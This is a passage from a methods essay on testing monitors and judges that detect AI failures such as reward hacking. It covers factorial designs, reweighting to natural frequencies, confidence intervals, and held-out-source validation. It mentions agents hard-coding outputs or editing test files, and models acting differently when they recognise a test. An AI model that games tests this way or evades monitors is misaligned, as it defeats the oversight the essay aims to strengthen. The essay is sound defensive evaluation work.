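AUROC was also lower on the agentic sources for the first four judges, by 0.08 to 0.12, so neither the threshold nor the share of reward hacks explains the gap. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest judge overall, instead did better on those sources by both measures.

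The six sources differ in much more than tool use, so the results don't establish that most judges struggle with agentic runs as such. Quan and colleagues list differences in the task, transcript length, the mix of reward hacks, how researchers elicited the hacks and how they checked the labels. The sources also contain outputs from different models. MALT and TRACE are the only agentic sources and the only ones with labels checked by people. Tool use and human checking are therefore aliased, as a main effect and an interaction can be in a small fractional design, and no analysis of these six sources can separate their effects. People may, for instance, have included subtle cases that an automatic rule would have missed.

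Training on some of the sources didn't remove the differences. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge on five sources and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six. AUROC improved for five of the held-out sources, but on School of Reward Hacks, a set of short language and coding tasks, it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. The judge also specialised in the response format it was trained on. After training on multiple-choice questions, it scored 0.999 on new ones but 0.492, about chance, on open-ended responses.

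### A crossed design for reward hacking

To separate the causes, an experimenter could use one model and one set of programming tasks, and prepare each task in two forms. In one form the model writes a single answer, and in the other it works over several turns with tools. Each form would run with a prompt that permits shortcuts and with a neutral prompt. Suppose a judge then has these invented AUROCs:

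| | Permissive prompt | Neutral prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single answer | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Several turns with tools | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The main effect of tool use is (0.93 + 0.83)/2 − (0.97 + 0.95)/2 = −0.08, and the main effect of the neutral prompt is (0.95 + 0.83)/2 − (0.97 + 0.93)/2 = −0.06. Comparing single answers under the permissive prompt with agentic runs under the neutral one would give 0.83 − 0.97 = −0.14, the sum of the two effects. Someone with only those two datasets might blame the whole drop on tool use. The two factors also interact, since tool use lowers AUROC by 0.04 under the permissive prompt and by 0.12 under the neutral one.

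Varying the labelling method doesn't require more runs. People and an automatic judge can both label every transcript without seeing each other's labels or the monitor's scores. The experimenter can then calculate the monitor's AUROC with each set of labels. If the gap in AUROC between single answers and agentic runs appears only with the human labels, the labelling method is part of the explanation.

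Transcript length is harder to control for because agentic runs are usually longer. The experimenter can add relevant documentation to the single-answer tasks until the transcripts have similar lengths, or compare only runs of similar length. But agentic runs may be hard to judge largely because they are long, in which case matching lengths would remove part of the effect that a developer cares about. It is best to report the gap both with and without matching.

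The shortcuts should also be comparable. A model can hard-code outputs in a single answer, but it can edit a test file only if it has access to that file. The AUROC should be calculated separately for each type of shortcut, and only types that occur both in single answers and in runs with tools can show the effect of tool use. The honest runs in each cell should come from the same tasks and prompt as the shortcuts. Otherwise the judge might only be detecting the permissive prompt.

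The neutral prompt requires the most runs. In Jiang and colleagues' read-only runs, shortcuts appeared 0.9% of the time, and at that rate collecting 200 would take more than 21,000 runs. Editable tests would reduce that to about 1,000, but nearly all of the shortcuts would be changes to the tests. A small pilot in each cell would show how many runs the experiment needs and which types of shortcut appear often enough to compare.

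## Checking a synthetic result against natural failures

A developer who has tested a monitor on synthetic failures can check the result against a few natural failures found later. Forty natural failures, for example, are too few to repeat a factorial experiment but enough to test one prediction. The developer uses the synthetic results to calculate how many of the forty the monitor should catch, then runs the monitor on them and compares the actual number with the prediction.

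Suppose an error monitor catches 90% of synthetic errors stated in a neutral tone and 50% of those stated in a confident tone. The design has equal numbers of each, so the developer reports a recall of 70%.

### Reweighting to natural frequencies

The figure of 70% applies only if half of the natural errors are confident. For any other mix, the developer weights each cell of the design by its share of the natural errors:

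predicted recall = Σ (natural share of the cell × recall in the cell).

If 80% of the natural errors are confident, the prediction is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%.

Social scientists face the same problem with conjoint experiments, factorial surveys in which people choose between invented profiles, such as two candidates for office. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the conjoint studies in major political science journals from 2014 to 2018 made every level of every attribute equally common. They reanalysed one such study, in which 1,583 people chose between candidates with 13 random attributes. Two thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of the 296 real Republican legislators.

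In the original data, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's support by only 0.09 percentage points. It raised support by 5.69 points when the other attributes were as common as among real Democratic legislators, and lowered it by 1.98 points when they were as common as among real Republican legislators. Both of these later figures come from simulating a new experiment with a model fitted to the original answers, so their narrow confidence intervals describe that simulated experiment. When de la Cuesta and colleagues reweighted the original answers directly, for congressional and presidential candidates together, the estimates had the same signs, but neither differed significantly from zero.

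Reweighting changes an attribute's effect only if the attribute interacts with others and the natural frequencies differ from those in the design. For presidential candidates, gender hardly interacted with the other attributes, so its effect stayed about the same after reweighting.

Reweighting also reduces precision. Each synthetic error gets a weight w, its cell's natural share divided by its share in the design, and the effective sample size is

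(Σw)² / Σw².

With 100 neutral and 100 confident errors, the weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the 200 errors have an effective sample size of 200²/272 = 147. It can be much smaller. If 200 errors are spread evenly over eight cells and 90% of natural errors belong to one of them, the effective sample size is only about 31. A developer who knows the natural frequencies beforehand should write more errors for the common cells.

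De la Cuesta and colleagues show that the separate frequency of each attribute is enough to reweight an effect if no three attributes interact. To predict recall, the developer also needs to know how often attributes occur together. Suppose a monitor catches 10% of errors that are both long and confident and 90% of all others, and that half of the natural errors are long and half are confident. The predicted recall is 70% if the two attributes are unrelated, 50% if every confident error is long, and 90% if none is.

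### Comparing the prediction with the natural sample

The monitor catches 14 of the 40 natural errors, or 35%. For a small sample, the Wilson interval is a good way to express the uncertainty. If p is the observed share, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The interval for 14 of 40 runs from about 22% to 50%. The prediction of 58% lies outside it, so the mix of tones doesn't explain the gap. No mix could produce a prediction of 35%, because the monitor catches half of the synthetic errors even in its worse cell.

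Splitting the sample by tone shows where the shortfall is. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Tone | Natural errors | Predicted catches | Actual catches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 8 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Confident | 32 | 16.0 | 8 |
| Both | 40 | 23.2 | 14 |

A monitor that catches 90% of neutral errors on average would catch six or fewer out of eight about 19% of the time, so chance could easily explain that row. A monitor that catches half of confident errors on average would catch eight or fewer out of 32 only about 0.4% of the time. Something about the natural confident errors makes them harder to detect than the synthetic ones.

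Before accepting this, the developer should check the labels. If five of the 40 "errors" are correct answers that the monitor rightly passed, its recall is 14 out of 35, or 40%, with an interval from 26% to 56%. The upper end of that interval is still slightly below 58%.

How the developer found the errors also matters. If the developer found most of them because the monitor flagged them, its recall will look too high. If they came from user complaints, they will be the errors that users notice. Reviewing a random sample of outputs avoids both problems but takes a lot of work. At the rate Lin and colleagues found in authentic peer reviews, a developer would have to read about 2,300 reviews to find 40 errors.

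A match between prediction and result would only modestly support the synthetic test. If the monitor had caught 22 of the 40 failures, the interval would have run from 40% to 69%. That range includes the predicted 58%, but the true recall could still be well below it.

### Finding what the design left out

The next step is to read the 26 errors the monitor missed alongside the 14 it caught. Readers should describe each error without knowing whether the monitor caught it, or they will tend to find whatever difference they expect. They can record the type of error, its position in the answer, the subject, and how many other errors the answer contains.

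Suppose the synthetic errors were all wrong dates and numbers, while 16 of the 32 natural confident errors were omissions. For example, an answer might correctly state that a medicine is safe for adults but leave out that it is dangerous during pregnancy. The monitor caught one of the 16 omissions and seven (44%) of the other 16 errors. That 44% is close to the 50% it caught in the synthetic test, so omissions could account for most of the gap between the synthetic and natural results.

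The developer found this explanation by searching the same 40 errors it explains, and a long enough search will nearly always find some difference. To test the explanation, the developer adds omissions to the design, measures how many the monitor catches, and predicts the recall for a new batch of natural errors. If the monitor catches 10% of synthetic confident omissions, and the proportions of the three kinds of error stay the same, the predicted recall is 0.2 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 42%.

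Counterfactual pairs can also start from natural errors. An editor takes a confidently worded answer with an omission that the monitor missed, and changes only the tone to neutral. In another copy, the editor keeps the confident tone and replaces the omission with a false statement about pregnancy. If the monitor catches the false statement but still misses the omission in the neutral version, the type of error matters more than the tone in that answer. Doing this for all 26 missed errors would test the design's attributes in realistic answers.

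### A classifier for synthetic and natural failures

Traces of the editing can also make synthetic errors easier to catch. *Lost in Speech* (2026) studied hallucination detectors for speech and transcripts using synthetic data in which the label matched perfectly with whether a person or a language model wrote the text. A detector could therefore have succeeded by recognising machine-written style. Detectors trained on these data did at least as well on the study's real-world examples as on the synthetic ones, with F1 scores of 0.819 against 0.786 for Russian and 0.883 against 0.863 for Kazakh. That result is reassuring only if authorship doesn't also reveal the label in the real-world examples.

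To look for such traces, the developer trains a classifier to tell synthetic failures from natural ones. Both groups should cover the same subjects and types of error, and the developer should delete the erroneous passage from each text. Otherwise the classifier may learn that synthetic errors are cruder, which is a legitimate reason for a monitor to catch them more often. The classifier then scores each failure it wasn't trained on for how synthetic it looks.

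With 40 failures of each kind, a classifier that only guesses can easily have an AUROC between about 0.37 and 0.63. An AUROC in that range is a weak pass, because a better classifier might still tell the two kinds apart.

A check of whether synthetic texts look real should use texts as long as those the monitor reads. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether course reviews were real or synthetic. It classified 93% of whole reviews correctly, but only 60% of single sentences. It flagged 97% of the whole synthetic reviews and 37% of the individual synthetic sentences, so a weak signal in each sentence seems to add up over a review. An experimenter who checked only single sentences might conclude that the synthetic text was realistic, even though a monitor that reads whole answers could easily recognise it as synthetic.

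A high AUROC for the classifier doesn't show that the monitor responds to the same traces. To test this, the developer compares the monitor's scores with the classifier's among the natural failures alone, then among the synthetic ones alone. Pooling the two groups would make a monitor that scores synthetic failures higher for any reason appear to follow the classifier.

If the monitor's scores don't rise with the classifier's scores within either group, the monitor passes. The classifier can recognise the synthetic failures, but the cues it uses probably don't explain the monitor's higher recall on them. If the scores do rise together, the monitor may be detecting traces of the writing method, and its recall on synthetic failures is probably too high. The correlation can have other causes, so the developer should also have the language model that wrote the synthetic failures rewrite some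 correct answers without adding errors. If the monitor's scores go up, it responds to the rewriting itself, and the developer needs a different way to write the failures.

### Whether several monitors rank alike

A synthetic test that gives the wrong recall may still be good enough for choosing between monitors. To check this, the developer runs several monitors on both synthetic and natural failures and compares the two rankings. Here is an invented example with five monitors, each set to the same false-alarm rate on natural correct answers. Monitor A is the one from the earlier example.

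| Monitor | Predicted recall from synthetic errors | Rank | Recall on 40 natural errors | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 81% | 1 | 47.5% | 2 |
| B | 75% | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| C | 66% | 3 | 45% | 3 |
| A | 58% | 4 | 35% | 4 |
| D | 50% | 5 | 20% | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement. If d is the difference between a monitor's two ranks and k the number of monitors, it is

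ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (k(k² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2/(5 × 24) = 0.9.

Five monitors can be ranked in 120 orders, and only five of these would agree this well with the ranking on natural failures, so the probability of this happening by chance is about 4%. The synthetic test overstates every monitor's recall, by 21 to 33.5 points, but it separates the weak monitors from the strong ones. It can't show which of B and E is better, since they differ by a single natural error.

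A pass therefore supports using the synthetic test to choose a monitor, but not quoting the recall measured on it. If the ranks disagree, the developer shouldn't use the synthetic test to choose monitors. For example, the three versions of the brain-scan measure SHAFE ranked in the opposite order on one kind of inserted error from their order on real errors. But disagreement is also to be expected if the monitors are about equally good and the natural sample is small.

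Comparing only two monitors, as Li and colleagues did with OptArgus and a single language model, provides very little evidence, because their order on synthetic and natural failures would match half the time by chance. Several versions of one monitor also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated monitors, since they probably share weaknesses.

Laugros and colleagues used a similar method with 21 image classifiers. They measured how much accuracy each classifier lost on synthetic corruptions and on five collections of natural images, then correlated the two losses. When they drew six corruptions from only two categories, such as blurs and colour changes, the average correlation was 0.668. With one corruption from each of six categories, it was 0.716. Among sets of twelve corruptions that covered all six categories, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680 as the corruptions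 became less evenly spread across the categories.

The pattern didn't hold for every collection. ImageNet-C, an older set of fifteen corruptions, predicted the losses on ImageNet-V2 better than the researchers' most varied sets, with a correlation of 0.857 against 0.785. For an error monitor, the comparable advice is to include many types of error in similar numbers when ranking monitors, and to weight them by their natural frequencies when predicting recall.

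### Survey experiments and Swiss citizenship votes

The best external check on this kind of experiment uses Swiss citizenship votes. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on individual immigrants' citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, origin, language skills and integration. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, asked whether a survey with invented applicants would have shown the same effects of these attributes as the votes did.

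In 2014 the researchers recruited 1,979 citizens from these municipalities and randomly assigned each person to one of five survey designs. Everyone completed ten tasks with applicants who varied in seven attributes. The researchers then compared 21 effects, such as the effect of coming from Turkey rather than the Netherlands, with the same effects in the real votes. They also ran one of the designs on students and staff at a university in Zurich.

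| Survey design | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 | 15 |
| Two applicants in a table, one must be chosen | 4 | 21 |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 |
| Two in a table, one must be chosen (university sample) | 7 | 28 |

An average error of 2 points is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because most of the real effects were small and a survey that showed no effects would have been close on many of them. The best design also reproduced the one large effect, which is stronger evidence. In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 points more likely to be rejected than similar Dutch applicants, and the best design showed nearly the same penalty, while the university sample showed none.

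The design that described one applicant in a paragraph looked most like the real leaflets, but it showed no significant effect of origin. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that people paid less attention when they saw one applicant at a time. In that design, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant, compared with 56% in the best design.

The surveys also predicted the overall rejection rate badly. The best design implied that about 21% of the real applicants would be rejected, but 37% were. An experiment can therefore measure the effects of attributes well and still badly misestimate how often an outcome occurs. Similarly, a synthetic test of a monitor could get the penalty for a confident tone roughly right while overstating the monitor's recall.

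The comparison between the surveys and monitors is imperfect, partly because the main reason to doubt the surveys hardly applies to monitors. People may answer a survey carelessly or hide a prejudice that they act on in a secret ballot, whereas a monitor runs the same program on synthetic and natural text. A language model might still behave differently when it recognises a test.

In another respect, the Swiss case was much easier, because the researchers knew what the leaflets had told voters about each applicant and could include the same attributes in the survey. Nobody has such a list for natural errors, and the omissions in the worked example show what can go wrong without one. The Swiss study also covers only one political decision in one country. Möller and Petzold (2026), in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, say that results vary widely across studies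 comparing such surveys with observed behaviour.

### When there are no natural failures

Before concluding that no natural failures are available, a developer should look at other models' outputs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched 8,600 real transcripts from SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding sessions. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public conversations as a substitute for the private ones that only AI companies can see. *MALT* (2025), a dataset from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains unprompted examples of reward hacking and similar behaviour by agents, along with prompted examples and harmless runs. METR built it because it had no reliable data for checking its own monitors.

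Before releasing a model, a company can replay users' earlier conversations and have the new model write the replies. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in GPT-5.4, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of challenging prompts. The study measured how often misbehaviour occurs, which is the information required for reweighting, but it did not measure whether a monitor catches it.

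Replaying agents' work is harder because another model has to imitate their tools' responses. According to the blog post *OpenAI's deployment simulation testing* (2026), a classifier could tell simulated runs from real ones 88.4% of the time when the imitating model had no additional context.

If none of this is possible, elicited failures are the next best option. Belikova and Rykov warn that such failures overrepresent the kinds that the eliciting conditions produce, so the developer should collect them from several sources that use different methods. One set might come from pressuring the model with an impossible task, another from withholding a document it needs, and a third from a different research group.

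The developer then holds out one whole source at a time to stand in for failures that nobody has seen yet. The developer uses only the remaining sources to train the monitor, word a judge's instructions, set the alarm threshold and make every other choice. Splitting each source at random into training and test sets gives a much easier test, because a monitor can rely on the source's recurring templates and labelling habits.

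A judge can perform much worse on sources it wasn't trained on. When Quan and colleagues trained a reward-hacking judge on all six of their sources, it had an AUROC of 0.997 on new examples from the same sources. When they held out each source in turn, the AUROC averaged 0.895 and ranged from 0.729 to 0.999. The test sets weren't identical, so the 0.997 and 0.895 figures are only roughly comparable.

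For this reason, the lowest result deserves as much attention as the average. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) tested a classifier that identifies which language model wrote a text, even after someone has rewritten it. Its accuracy was above 99% on the kinds of rewriting included in its training. When the researchers left out one of the four kinds at a time, accuracy on the omitted kind averaged 95.7%, but it was only 83.4% for rewrites that changed the style.

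Recall on natural failures could be lower than even the lowest result, because natural failures may differ from all of the sources. The developer should therefore avoid predicting recall in ordinary use and narrow the claim to something like "the monitor caught 60% to 85% of elicited errors from four sources, and we have not tested it on natural errors". For an attribute, a safe claim would be that adding "definitely" to wrong answers of these kinds reduces the monitor's recall.

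### What to report

A report of a paired or factorial test should state:

- the monitor's exact version, instructions and threshold, and the data that the developer used to choose them;
- the effect that the test measures, with the edit, what the edit had to leave unchanged, and the outputs to which it applies;
- the number of original answers and of different wordings, and the result for each wording;
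- who or what wrote the variants, how many the developer discarded and why, and which off-target changes remained;
- the number of texts and the result in every cell of the design, including the cells that rarely occur naturally;
- where the natural failures came from, how someone found them, who labelled them, and how well the labellers agreed;
- the natural frequency of each cell, the source of that figure, and the effective sample size after reweighting;
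- the predicted recall, and whether the developer wrote it down before running the monitor on the natural failures;
- the actual recall with its confidence interval, and the false-alarm rate on natural outputs without failures;
- the results of the classifier test and the ranking test, including the number of monitors compared;
- the result for each source of elicited failures when the developer held it out;
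- the kinds of failure that the test did not include.
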